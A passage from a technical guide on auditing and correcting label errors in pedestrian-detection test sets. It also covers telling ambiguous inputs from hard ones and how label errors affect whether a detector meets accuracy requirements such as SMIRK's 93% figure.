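2. Draw whole images at random from the test set, including those without any labelled pedestrian, and take a few from each of many recordings.

3. Have two reviewers mark every pedestrian independently, without seeing the existing labels or each other's. Suppose the first finds 380 people, the second finds 370, and 350 are the same. Together they have found 400. If they overlooked people independently, the total would be about 380 × 370 / 350, or 402, so two people would have escaped both. The real number is probably higher, since both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult people.

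4. Compare the reviewers' marks with the existing labels and let a third person settle the differences, using the rest of the recording where it helps. Objects that the recording and guideline do not settle go on a separate list of contested cases.

5. Calculate the rate and its interval. If 24 of the 400 people have no label, the rate is 6.0%, and the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which also works for small rates) runs from 4.1% to 8.8%. If the missing people cluster in a few crowded scenes, so that the sample is worth only 200 independent cases, the interval widens to between 3.5% and 10.2%. Labels for objects that don't exist, misplaced boxes and wrong classes each need their own rate.

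6. Correct the whole test set. An error finder can suggest where to start, but the kinds of error that the audit revealed should guide the search. If most of the missing people were behind parked cars, somebody has to look behind the parked cars in every image.

7. Audit again with a new random sample and, if possible, new reviewers. Suppose this finds 8 missing people among 400, or 2.0%, with an interval from 1.0% to 3.9%. It lies wholly below the first interval, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Checking the original sample again would prove little, because the team has already corrected every error it found there.

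The estimated error rate also depends on how thoroughly reviewers search. When Penquitt and colleagues checked their new pedestrian labels in 200 KITTI images, they found two missing people in about 380. In the four-dataset study, the experts judged that the new KITTI labels missed 11.6% of objects across all classes. Distant cars may explain much of that gap, but a much more thorough search could also produce it.

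### When corrections make the labels worse

Corrected labels can also be wrong. In the KITTI pedestrian study, the quickest way to confirm a proposed box was to ask 11 people only whether the object was a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred new errors. The researchers concluded that low-quality checking adds more errors than it removes. Their most careful check collected an average of 48 answers per box and took 125 seconds. They counted the new errors by comparing against these careful labels, so the count includes cases on which careful annotators might still differ.

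Random variation in small votes causes some of the damage. Suppose 45% of all annotators would call a certain figure a pedestrian. A majority of 11 randomly chosen annotators would still call it a pedestrian about 37% of the time, and a majority of 33 about 28% of the time. Repeated corrections will therefore keep moving contested objects in and out of the reference list. Giving these objects a soft label or an ignore region is better than voting again.

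Automatic deletion can also remove valid labels. When Vasa and colleagues let their tool clean KITTI labels with 758 planted errors, it removed 696 of the errors and 46 valid labels. They suspect that many of the 46 were rare or difficult cases. If software deletes the hardest pedestrians from a test set, a detector's measured miss rate falls even though the detector performs no better on the road.

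Checking only one detector's detections has a similar effect. Reviewers who confirm its unmatched detections turn some of its false alarms into correct answers, but they never look for people it missed, so the corrected labels favour that detector over others. Teams that can't do a full search should at least not use the system under test to find errors in its own test set.

Reviewers may also apply a newer guideline than the original annotators did, as happened with KITTI's ignore regions. If the log doesn't attribute the resulting corrections to the rule change, the first audit will make the annotators look more careless than they were.

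### What the standard and the law ask

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on safety and AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle. Developers derive requirements for the data from the safety requirements, check the data against them, and analyse how shortcomings such as wrong labels could make the vehicle unsafe. The document sets no maximum error rate, so the developer has to choose one and justify it.

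Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It also lists annotation and labelling among the steps that developers have to manage.

Article 10 does not bind carmakers directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval regulations, and Article 10 is not one of them, so it has no starting date for vehicles. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 10's requirements will apply to vehicles only through such rules, and the wording may change.

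The Act does not define "error" for this purpose, and "free of errors" can't mean "true" for a contested label, because such a label has no single right answer. A workable reading is that the labels follow the guideline in force, the developer has measured and reduced deviations from it, and the records identify the objects on which careful annotators still differ. An audit with a stated interval and a list of contested cases would be reasonable evidence of this. A claim of zero errors would be less credible, because many objects were still missing after 5,000 hours of relabelling.

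Whether data are complete also depends on their purpose. KITTI's original labels may have been complete enough for comparing detectors, because every detector's score left out the same regions, but they are not complete enough to show that a car detects pedestrians within 80 m. An adult at 80 m is about 16 pixels tall in KITTI's images, and most of the objects missing from its labels are about that size.

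## Telling ambiguous inputs from hard ones

An audit of reference labels leaves a list of contested cases. Some have a right answer that nobody has yet worked hard enough to find, and the owner of a requirement can fairly hold a system to it. In others, the data and the guideline don't settle the label, so a "missed pedestrian" may mean only that the system's output matched the label chosen by the other half of the annotators. Both kinds can have a high rate of disagreement, but a short test distinguishes them.

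### A test in three steps

1. Hold the recording and the guideline fixed, and add care. Give annotators more time, enlarge the image, bring in experts and collect more independent answers. If the answers converge, the input was hard but determinate.

2. If they do not converge, add evidence, such as the frames before and after, the lidar points or a second camera. If the answers converge now, the single frame was ambiguous although the world was not.

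3. If careful people with ample evidence still differ, the definition is at fault, and somebody has to amend the guideline.

The order matters, because a team that adds care and evidence together can't tell which of them settled the case.

Adding annotators doesn't always produce agreement, but it shows whether a split is real. Suppose 7 of 11 people call a figure a pedestrian. The 95% interval for the share among all annotators is about 35% to 85%. If the tally after 44 answers is 38 to 6, the early split was mostly chance. If it is 28 to 16, the interval narrows to 49% to 76%, and the split is probably real.

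Response times can help direct extra care to doubtful objects. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four datasets, annotators took about 1.7 seconds per answer on KITTI objects that needed only 11 answers and about 2.3 seconds per answer on those that received 44. Slow answers are therefore a simple warning sign of a contested object, but they don't show whether it is hard or ambiguous.

The same study contains signs of both ambiguous and hard inputs. Three experts estimated how likely randomly chosen objects were to belong to a given class, and the researchers compared these estimates with the crowd's votes. For KITTI objects that the experts were unsure about, the average share of crowd votes for the class was 0.42, so expertise had not removed the doubt. For objects they found clear, the average was 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The crowd had evidently split on some objects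 that were clear to an expert, and those were hard rather than ambiguous.

Annotators should record their answers before they discuss them, because a group can converge on its most confident member's answer. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of group judgments, uses different remedies for ambiguity and for disagreement. One of them is deliberation, but according to the study, how well it works depends on the task and on having participants who can argue well and cooperate.

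A weakness of the third step is that annotators may still disagree because nobody recorded the evidence that would settle the matter. Asking them what they think was there is a simple way to check. If they describe the same facts but choose different classes, the problem is the definition. If one describes a man riding and another describes a man walking, there isn't enough recorded evidence to tell which is right.

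Whether a pedestrian is ambiguous or only hard to label depends on the input. Elaine Herzberg was hard to label but unambiguous in the full Tempe recording, while a single early camera frame of her was ambiguous. Reports of the share of "ambiguous" pedestrians should therefore state what the annotators were shown.

### The four recurring cases

| Case | Question in dispute | More care with one frame | More evidence | Result |
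|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wheeling a bicycle, 10 m away in daylight | pedestrian or cyclist? | no change | no change | definition at fault |
| The same person, 70 m away at dusk | walking or riding? | no change | later frames show the legs and the speed | frame ambiguous |
| Poster on a bus shelter | real or printed? | the edge of the paper and the lettering give it away | not needed | hard but determinate |
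| Figure in a shop window | inside or reflected? | settles it if the same walker is in view on the pavement | otherwise, the figure's movement as the car passes | hard, or frame ambiguous |
| Legs behind a van | standing or sitting? | no change | the person steps out | frame ambiguous |
| Legs behind a van | visible part or whole body in the box? | no change | no change | definition at fault |

Any of the four cases can fall into a different category of the scheme when the details change. A poster 70 m away may show no edge or lettering, so annotators need later frames or a flat patch of lidar points to recognise it. If everyone agrees that the poster is printed paper but some still mark it because the guideline says "human figure", the definition needs revising.

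For the shop window, video from a moving car is usually better extra evidence than lidar. A reflection shifts against the window differently from a person standing behind it. Lidar can return misleading points there because glass lets some laser pulses through and reflects others.

Annotators looking at the legs behind the van agree at once that somebody is there, but they need the next few frames to tell what the person is doing and a rule to draw the box. A team that asks only "is this label right?" would mix these three judgments. In *Garbage in, Garbage out*, a bachelor's thesis on pedestrian detection, Scholz (2024) asked separately whether the object was a human being, whether the person was on a bicycle or motorbike, and whether the figure was a reflection, a statue or a picture. Answers to separate questions show what annotators disagree about as well as how much they disagree.

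### A score for ambiguity

A large test set contains too many objects to put each one through three steps, so testers need a way to choose candidates. Schwirten and colleagues calculate a score from annotators' answers to the question "Is it a human being?":

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − q/n) × 2 × |y/(n − q) − 1/2|

Here n is the number of answers, y is the number of "yes" answers, and q is the number of "can't tell" answers. If everybody answers "can't tell", we define the score as 1.

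Suppose six of ten annotators answer "yes", two answer "no" and two answer "can't tell". Of the eight who decided, 75% chose "yes", which is 0.25 away from an even split. Doubling this gives 0.5, and multiplying by 0.8, the share of annotators who decided, gives 0.4. The ambiguity score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Schwirten and colleagues illustrate medium ambiguity with scores of 0.4 to 0.49 and high ambiguity with scores above 0.65.

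Ten "yes" or ten "no" answers score 0, and an even split scores 1. Eight "yes" and two "no" score 0.4, while eight "yes" and two "can't tell" score 0.2, so an opposing answer raises the score more than an undecided one.

The score measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. If five hurried annotators disagree with five careful ones, the score is 1, the same as when ten experts split evenly over a blurred image. The score can also vary by chance when there are few answers. If 90% of all annotators would recognise a figure as human and the rest would say "no", a panel of ten will still produce a score of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. Scholz noticed that people standing behind parked cars with only their heads visible often scored high without necessarily being very ambiguous. The score is useful for choosing objects to test, but a high score alone is a poor reason to discard an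 object.

### What removing ambiguous pedestrians did

Schwirten and colleagues nevertheless tried discarding them to see how this would affect a detector. Scholz, a co-author of their paper, describes the same experiment in more detail in his thesis, so the two accounts are not independent. He wrote the thesis at Quality Match, a company that checks annotations, where two of his co-authors on the paper worked.

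The images came from EuroCity Persons, whose published labels don't include individual annotators' answers, so the researchers had a model estimate most of the scores. Annotators first answered the questions about people in 6,000 training images, with five answers per question where all agreed and up to ten where they did not. A neural network trained on these answers learned to predict how a crowd would respond to "Is the object in the box a human being?", and then estimated a score for every labelled person in the training and test images. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes the method. The method treats all answers about an object as interchangeable, regardless of who gave them, so it cannot distinguish an annotator's carelessness from real disagreement in the crowd.

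Removing everyone with a score of 0.65 or more cut the training data by 8.6%. Scholz chose this threshold largely by looking at examples, because the scores had no natural gap. The researchers then trained one detector on the full training set and another on the reduced set, and ran both on the full test set.

| | Trained on everyone | Trained without ambiguous people |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 18,352 | 17,701 |
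| People missed | 3,001 | 3,652 |
| False detections | 2,929 | 1,982 |
| Miss rate | 14.1% | 17.1% |

False detections fell by about a third, which supports the researchers' view that training on ambiguous examples makes a detector report people who aren't there. But misses rose by more than a fifth, so the second detector is further from meeting a requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians.

The researchers' own measure is the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over nine levels of false detections, from one per hundred images to one per image. The detector trained without ambiguous people did better on this measure in every group except people who were 40% to 80% hidden. Across all people, however, its log-average miss rate was only 0.003 lower, which could be chance because each detector was trained only once.

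They also turned ambiguous people in the test data into ignore regions, because deleting the labels would have made every detection of such a person count as a false positive. A threshold of 0.65 excluded 7.3% of the test pedestrians from scoring, and a threshold of 0.5 excluded about 15%. Both detectors improved, as expected when the hardest cases are removed. With the stricter threshold, the advantage on all people grew to 0.01, and the detector trained on the reduced data also caught up on partly hidden people.

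An earlier trial used annotators' actual answers instead of estimates, and only the 6,000 images. Scholz filtered the labels at three levels of strictness and added people the labels had missed. The most strictly filtered set did better than EuroCity's original labels for clearly visible people and for small ones. But unfiltered new labels from a commercial supplier did better still in every group except heavily hidden people, for whom the original labels were best. The evidence for removing ambiguous people from training data is therefore mixed.

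We can learn little from the two trials about a person wheeling a bicycle. In the trial on 6,000 images, Scholz removed people whom annotators judged to be on a bicycle or motorbike, and people for whom this vote was tied. But he applied these filters together with others, so their separate effect is unknown. The later filtering by estimated score depended only on whether the object was human, and a person pushing a bicycle 10 m away scores close to 0 on that question even if annotators disagree about the class.

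### Removing the people or keeping them

Schwirten and colleagues recommend inspecting examples and then removing highly ambiguous data up to a threshold. They ask whether missing a barely recognisable figure should count as much against a detector as missing a plainly visible pedestrian. If annotators cannot tell what the figure is, part of the score is luck. Scholz estimated how much luck affected the published ranking of detectors on EuroCity Persons. He counted 138 very ambiguous labels and about 100 real people without labels, and assumed first that all these cases went in a detector's favour and then that none did. The difference could move a detector by up to eight places, but this is an extreme range because no real detector would be so consistently lucky or unlucky.

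The objection to removal is that ambiguous people are often occluded. Among people with scores around 0.79, nearly half were more than 80% hidden, and Schwirten and colleagues acknowledge that removal disproportionately takes out hidden people. A car can still hit them. For example, someone about to step out from behind a parked van may be visible only as a pair of legs that annotators label differently.

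Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled pedestrians, 70 of them ambiguous. The system finds 880 of the 930 clear ones and 35 of the 70 ambiguous ones. Its detection rate is 91.5%, so it fails a 93% requirement. If the 70 become ignore regions, the rate is 880 out of 930, or 94.6%, and the same system passes.

Those who favour removing doubtful labels can reply that false detections are dangerous too. Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second because it feared false alarms, so a third fewer false detections is a real gain. Schwirten and colleagues also suggest replacing the lost training data by collecting more data on under-represented cases or generating variations of existing images. A team can also train without doubtful labels and still test on every person who was there.

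For the 70 ambiguous people in the test set, a plain yes or no overstates what the labels can support, so it is most useful to report their results separately. Scholz proposes a category for unambiguous people and a range for the score at several ambiguity thresholds. Here, the report would give 94.6% for the 930 clear people and 50% for the 70 ambiguous ones, with the number of hidden people in each group. Readers could then see that the system finds only half of the ambiguous people, which neither the overall score of 91.5% nor the 94.6% shows.

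Testers should put the 70 through the three steps before reporting them. Suppose later frames show that 50 are people and 10 are bins or posters, while 10 stay unresolved. The 50 return to the main list, because they were on the road whether or not one frame showed them clearly. If the system found 25 of them, its rate is 905 out of 980, or 92.3%. Suppose it also reported 6 of the 10 unresolved objects. Its rate would be 92.4% if only those 6 were people and 92.0% if only the other 4 were. The system fails in both cases, so testers don't need to resolve the last 10. Removing all 70 based on a score would have hidden 25 missed people.

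### Disagreement as information or as noise

The dispute over removal reflects a more general one about what disagreement is. Barbara Plank, who works on language technology, introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for cases where, as *EVADE* (2025) summarises it, annotators give different but plausible labels to the same item. On this view, keeping only a single "correct" label discards information. Lars Schmarje and colleagues made a similar case for images in their 2022 benchmark, *Is one annotation enough?* Schmarje also worked with Penquitt on relabelling KITTI and the other three datasets, and that study keeps the annotators' disagreement for the same reason.

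The older view is that most annotator disagreement comes from poor work. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) as an example of research that treats disagreement mainly as noise or error, and notes that machine learning has long assumed one true label per item.

Some of the best evidence that disagreement carries information comes from language. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another when one of the two had several meanings. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. When the researchers reworded the sentences so that only one meaning remained, kappa rose to 0.67. Clarifying the input, which corresponds to adding evidence in the second step, raised agreement without the need for more careful annotators.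 On average, 93.7% of the annotators accepted every correct reading of an ambiguous sentence. The researchers had chosen these sentences for their ambiguity, though, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. But choosing the better answer is partly a matter of taste, unlike judging whether a figure is made of paper.

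Studies of street images give more support to the view that annotators disagree because of mistakes rather than ambiguous inputs. In the five-annotator study by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most disputes about an object's class had only one dissenter, which the researchers attributed mostly to slips. In their KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators agreed strongly on most boxes and that hasty checking introduced more errors than it removed.

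Scholz analysed the detectors' mistakes and found both label errors and ambiguous inputs in one test set. About 100 of each detector's "false" detections were people whom the labels had missed but annotators recognised almost unanimously. Of the people whom the detectors had "missed", 193 were figures that annotators could not identify, and some may not have been people. A team that treated every dispute the same way, as error or as legitimate variation, would either keep voting on the 193 or never add the 100 to the labels.

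Recent work tries to separate annotation errors from genuine variation in labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a fault in the labelling tool. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors, while genuine variation would remain. The 2024 dataset VariErr applies this definition to sentence pairs. Annotators explain their labels, and in a second round people judge whether each explanation supports the label. *EVADE* examines whether language models can write and check such explanations.

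In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a statistical framework to split the variation in labels into item difficulty, annotator bias, situational noise, and "relational alignment", roughly how a particular annotator relates to a particular item. The framework also includes a diagnostic for whether a task fits better with one shared truth or with a separate truth for each annotator.

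For pedestrian labels, asking annotators for their reasons adds little work to the test. A second person can check a reason such as "both feet are on the pedals" against the image, and an answer such as "I clicked the wrong box" identifies the label as an error. A plausible reason isn't enough, however, if the rest of the recording settles the question. An annotator may have good reason to label a distant poster as a man waiting for a bus, but the label is still wrong if the poster is recognizable three frames later. In perception data, a disagreement should count as genuine variation only if it remains after annotators have taken extra care and seen the extra evidence.

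## Setting an accuracy figure that the labels can support

In the last example, a system that found 92.3% of pedestrians failed a 93% requirement by 0.7 points. Label errors alone can change a result by that much, so whoever chooses the figure needs to know the size and direction of their effect.

The 93% comes from SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains its complete safety case, including the performance requirements for the part that recognises pedestrians in camera images. These requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision.

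| Quantity | Requirement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | within 80 m |
| Miss rate | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False detections | at most 0.1% per image, or one in 1,000 images | within 80 m |
| Sequences of five images, at ten images a second | in 99% of them, no pedestrian missed in more than one image | within 80 m |
| Position | within 50 cm of the actual position | within 80 m |
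| Processing speed | at least ten images a second | – |

The 80 m has a physical basis, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers about 78 m in four seconds. The 93% has a weaker basis, because Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety arguments for machine learning, and then confirmed in tests that SMIRK could meet it. Using it is reasonable for a demonstrator that won't be installed in a car, but that doesn't show that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable on a road.

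"Accuracy" also needs a definition. It normally includes correct rejections, but these can't be counted in object detection because nobody can list every place where a detector rightly reported nothing. Borg and colleagues found the evaluation of object detection so unintuitive that they recommended internal training for project teams. Below, 93% means the share of reference pedestrians that the system detects, which allows a miss rate of 7%.

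### Labels without annotators

SMIRK's labels contain no annotator errors because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script computes the boxes from those pixels. The project could therefore require that every pedestrian be correctly labelled, and that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

Human annotators could not meet that standard with the same camera on a real road. SMIRK's images are 752 pixels wide and cover 45 degrees. At 80 m, an adult 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide is about 20 pixels high and 6 wide, so the permitted error in width is about half a pixel. The position requirement is even harder to check from an image. At that distance, a one-pixel difference in a person's apparent height changes the estimated distance by about 4 m, eight times the permitted 50 cm. Testers would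 need lidar or another instrument to measure the reference position.

The simulator achieves exact labels by leaving out most of what makes labelling difficult. The scenes contain at most one pedestrian, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. Bicycles and people who sit or lie on the road are outside the system's scope. The software library supplied eight human figures, of which the team reserved three for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Because the labels are exact, a result of 93% on these scenes reflects only the system's errors, but on real streets the same figure has to allow for annotators' errors too.

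### How spurious labels fail a good system

Suppose a share *q* of the reference pedestrians are spurious, for example posters or bins that an annotator marked as people. The system misses real pedestrians at a true rate *m*, and *f* is the chance that it also reports a pedestrian at a spurious label. The test counts a miss whenever the system reports nothing at a label, so

measured miss rate = (1 − q)m + q(1 − f)

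In an illustrative test with 1,000 reference labels, *m* = 5%, *q* = 3% and *f* = 0, the system misses 48.5 of the 970 real pedestrians on average. It also correctly ignores the 30 spurious labels, but the test counts them as misses. The measured miss rate is therefore 7.85%, and the system fails the test even though its true miss rate of 5% meets the 7% limit. For the same system, a spurious label rate of just over 2% would raise the measured miss rate from 5% to 7%.

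The result also depends on *f*. If the system reports a pedestrian at every poster that annotators mislabelled, its measured miss rate falls to 4.85%. It passes if it does so for at least about 28% of them, and none of these reports counts as a false detection. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, the driver can usually still brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance to counteract braking for something that isn't there. The spurious labels therefore make it easier for a system to pass if it has the hazard that the driver can do least about.

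A misplaced box can do the same damage as a spurious one if it overlaps too little with the system's correct box.

The requirement on sequences is even more sensitive to labeling errors. An error in one image does little harm, because the rule tolerates one missed image in five. But an annotator who takes a poster for a person will probably mark it in all five images, and a system that ignores it then fails the whole sequence. If 1% of the sequences contain such a poster, they use up the entire allowance for failures. The system's random misses count against the same allowance. If it misses people at random in 7% of images, only about 96% of sequences pass. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%.

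### How missing labels pass a bad one

Missing labels have the opposite effect. Suppose the labels omit a share *u* of the real pedestrians, and the system misses a share *g* of those omitted people. Then

true miss rate = (1 − u) × measured miss rate + u × g

Annotators have labelled 900 of 1,000 real pedestrians. The system misses 45 of the 900, so its measured miss rate is 5%. If it also misses half of the 100 unlabelled pedestrians, it has missed 95 people, and its true miss rate is 9.5%. These inputs are illustrative too, but the omission rate is plausible. In their relabelling study, Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels of four datasets missed between 11% and 42% of objects. A high value of *g* is also plausible, since annotators and detectors tend to overlook the same small or half-hidden people.

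The system found the other 50 unlabelled people, and the test counts each of them as a false detection. If the 1,000 pedestrians are spread over 5,000 images, that is ten false detections per 1,000 images, ten times SMIRK's limit. A developer who responds by raising the confidence threshold will make the system miss more real people.

Correcting the labels of real images shifts measured results by similar amounts. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) corrected the labels of Caltech, then one of the most popular pedestrian benchmarks, recorded from a car in Los Angeles. Checkerboards, the best published detector at the time, had a log-average miss rate of 18.5% on the original labels and 15.8% on the corrected ones. The researchers' own best detector went from 14.2% to 10.0%, a shift about twice the margin between a 5% system and a 7%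 limit.

Some of the original labels were systematically misplaced. Annotators had marked people in only some of the video frames, and software had filled in the boxes for the frames in between by assuming straight-line motion, but people bob up and down as they walk. This made no noticeable difference at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 even the boxes that experts drew by hand scored poorly against the labels. Even a flawless detector can therefore fail a requirement that combines a high detection rate with a strict overlap threshold.

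### The agreement ceiling

Annotators who contradict each other also limit how well any system can score. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimate this limit, which they call label convergence, by scoring one annotator as if they were a detector:

1. Take images that two people have labelled independently under the same guideline.
2. Choose at random whose labels serve as the reference. The other person's boxes serve as detections, all with the same confidence of 0.99, because annotators don't state one.
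3. Calculate mean average precision (mAP), in this case averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.
4. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times, each time with a random tenth of the images, and take the range that contains 95% of the results.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst applied the method to 5,000 doubly labelled images from LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs. Scores averaged 65.1 mAP and ranged from 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, a strong detector, scored 66.8 on the same images. They conclude that current models have enough capacity for LVIS and that its labels now limit the score.

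This evidence doesn't transfer directly to a pedestrian requirement, because LVIS is not a driving dataset and its 1,203 classes give annotators far more to disagree about. The range also reflects variation between samples of 500 images, so it is wider than the uncertainty about the average for all 5,000.

For images with three or more annotators, the researchers estimated the ceiling from Krippendorff's alpha, using a straight line fitted to datasets where they had both alpha and a ceiling. The best published models scored far below the ceiling on historical document pages (50 mAP against 80 to 84) and chest X-rays (31 against 44 to 50), so developers working on either task can still gain a lot from better models.

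The owner of a pedestrian requirement can run a simpler version of the test by measuring the share of one annotator's pedestrians that a second annotator also marks as pedestrians. In the earlier example with 100 people, the second annotator also marked 80 of the first one's 86 pedestrians, or 93%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 97%. To meet a 93% requirement on such labels, the system must match the first annotator's pedestrian labels as often as the second annotator did.

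### Why a system can pass the ceiling

A system can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because both annotators' mistakes affect the agreement between them. "Ceiling" is therefore too strong a word for that agreement. Suppose two annotators each put 10% of people in the wrong one of two classes, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of people, but a system that always gives the right class agrees with either annotator on 90%.

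Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst describe how a system can score above the annotators' agreement rate by learning the convention that most of them follow. Suppose the guideline has no rule for people wheeling bicycles, and 80% of the labels come from annotators who call them pedestrians and the rest from annotators who call them riders. Two labels drawn at random agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always answers "pedestrian" matches 80% of the labels without detecting anything the annotators missed. If each group had produced half the labels, both figures would be 50%, which is why the researchers advise dividing the work evenly.

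The Caltech corrections show how strongly a detector adapts to the labels it learns from. Zhang and colleagues trained ACF, a simple detector, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones, and scored each version against both sets. Lower scores are better.

| ACF trained on | Miss rate on original labels | Miss rate on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| original labels | 36.9% | 41.0% |
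| corrected labels | 41.3% | 34.3% |

Each version did better on the kind of label it had learned from, so the choice of test labels decided which one scored best. A system that scores above the ceiling may have averaged out the annotators' random slips or copied their habits. Test labels from a new group of annotators working from the same guideline would help tell the two apart, because copying the old group's habits would no longer raise the score.

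### Human baselines in pedestrian detection

A human baseline also treats people as detectors, but compares them with machines on the same test. Zhang and colleagues created one for Caltech in 2016 by showing domain experts single frames in random order, so the experts, like most detectors, could not use movement. The experts marked each person with a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software drew the box from that line.

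Two annotators labelled about a tenth of the images twice, and their results differed by a single box at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That is close agreement, but Caltech's images show fairly empty streets. If the test images had as few people as the training images, about one in every three, the comparison covered only about 130 people.

The experts beat every detector of the time. At a detection rate of about 95%, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts did. Two years later, *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar gap on KAIST, a dataset that pairs colour images with thermal ones. At about two false detections per 100 images, the best detectors missed eight times as many people as the human annotators did.

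Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023) later reported in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* that their detector, LSFM, was the first to beat the human baseline on Caltech. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard *pedestrian detection on caltech* lists it with a miss rate of 0.87%, compared with 1.71% for the next best detector.

The comparison does not show that detectors now see pedestrians better than people do. It uses only the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. With SMIRK's camera, an adult 50 pixels tall is about 31 m away, so a test limited to such people would not measure performance over most of an 80 m range. LSFM also learned from Caltech's corrected labels, while the experts had only their own judgement of single frames, without the motion a driver sees.

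Detectors do much worse on people who are mostly hidden. The log-average miss rates in the table are for Cascade R-CNN, a strong general-purpose detector, and come from *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | At least 65% visible | 20% to 65% visible |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 6.2% | 55.3% |
| CityPersons | 11.2% | 37.1% |
| EuroCity Persons | 6.6% | 33.3% |

The leaderboard lists LSFM at 19.5% in a second column, which has no heading but is probably for heavily hidden people. Hasan and colleagues found that detectors trained on one dataset did considerably worse on another, even when the two looked alike, whereas Khan and colleagues say that LSFM generalises well to unseen data. Either way, outperforming people on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on other streets.

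Published miss rates are also measured at far higher false-detection rates than SMIRK allows. The lowest rate included in the usual average is one false detection per 100 images, ten times SMIRK's limit. When Zhang and colleagues extended the range down to one per 10,000 images, the miss rate of their best detector on the corrected labels rose from 10.0% to 20.8%. An owner who copies a benchmark figure into a requirement should also copy the false-detection level and the benchmark subset used to measure it.

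### Checking a figure against the labels

The following procedure starts from what the vehicle needs, because a figure chosen to suit the labels may be too weak for the road.

1. Write down the figure with its conditions: the distance, the guideline version, the confidence threshold, the limit on false detections and the overlap rule. One figure for all pedestrians may be too coarse. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that the usual subsets don't allow an evaluation that fits the application. They use the pixel-level outlines in Cityscapes to sort possible errors by rule, and propose a miss rate filtered by those categories. An owner could set a strict figure for plainly visible people in the car's path, where labels are most reliable, and a separate one for people who are mostly hidden.

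2. Estimate the label error within those conditions by auditing a random sample, as described earlier. Keep the counts of spurious and omitted pedestrians apart, because they push the result in opposite directions.

3. Score the system twice on the audited sample, once against the old labels and once against the corrected ones. This avoids having to guess *f* and *g*.

4. Compare the difference with the margin, which is the gap between the limit and the system's corrected miss rate. The uncertainty from the size of the sample has to fit into the same gap.

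For example, auditors check a sample with 1,000 reference labels and find that 10 of them do not mark people. They also find 41 unlabeled people, so the corrected list has 1,031 labels. The system misses 50 of the 990 correctly labeled people and 20 of the 41 people who had no label. It reports nothing at 7 of the 10 spurious labels. Its miss rate against the original labels is 57 out of 1,000, or 5.7%. Against the corrected labels, it is 70 out of 1,031, or 6.8%.

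Correcting the labels changed the miss rate by 1.1 points and left it 0.2 points under the 7% limit. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 5.4% to 8.5%, so this test can't show that the system complies. A system that missed only 40 of the 1,031 would have an interval from 2.9% to 5.2% and would pass comfortably on the same labels.

When the margin is too small, the owner can lower the demand, clean the test set or change the kind of requirement.

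Lowering the requirement is easy to do and easy to abuse. Suppose 3% of the labels are spurious, and the owner raises the permitted miss rate from 7% to 10% to allow for them. The good system from the earlier example, with a measured miss rate of 7.85%, now passes. So does a system that reports a pedestrian at every mislabelled poster and misses 10.3% of real people. A lower requirement is defensible if something else in the vehicle makes up the difference, or if it drops precision that nobody needs. Emergency braking depends more on detecting that somebody is behind the van than on the exact edges of the box, so a looser overlap threshold may do no harm. The owner can also shorten the distance to which the figure applies, provided that the car drives slowly enough to stop within it.

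Cleaning the test set makes sense when most of its label errors have a right answer. It takes priority over cleaning the training data, because the test labels determine whether the result is credible. Better training labels can still help the system meet the accuracy figure. On KAIST, Li and colleagues cut their detector's miss rate from 11.6% to 7.5% by training it on corrected labels, with the test labels unchanged. But even a thorough relabelling leaves errors, as Penquitt and colleagues' did.

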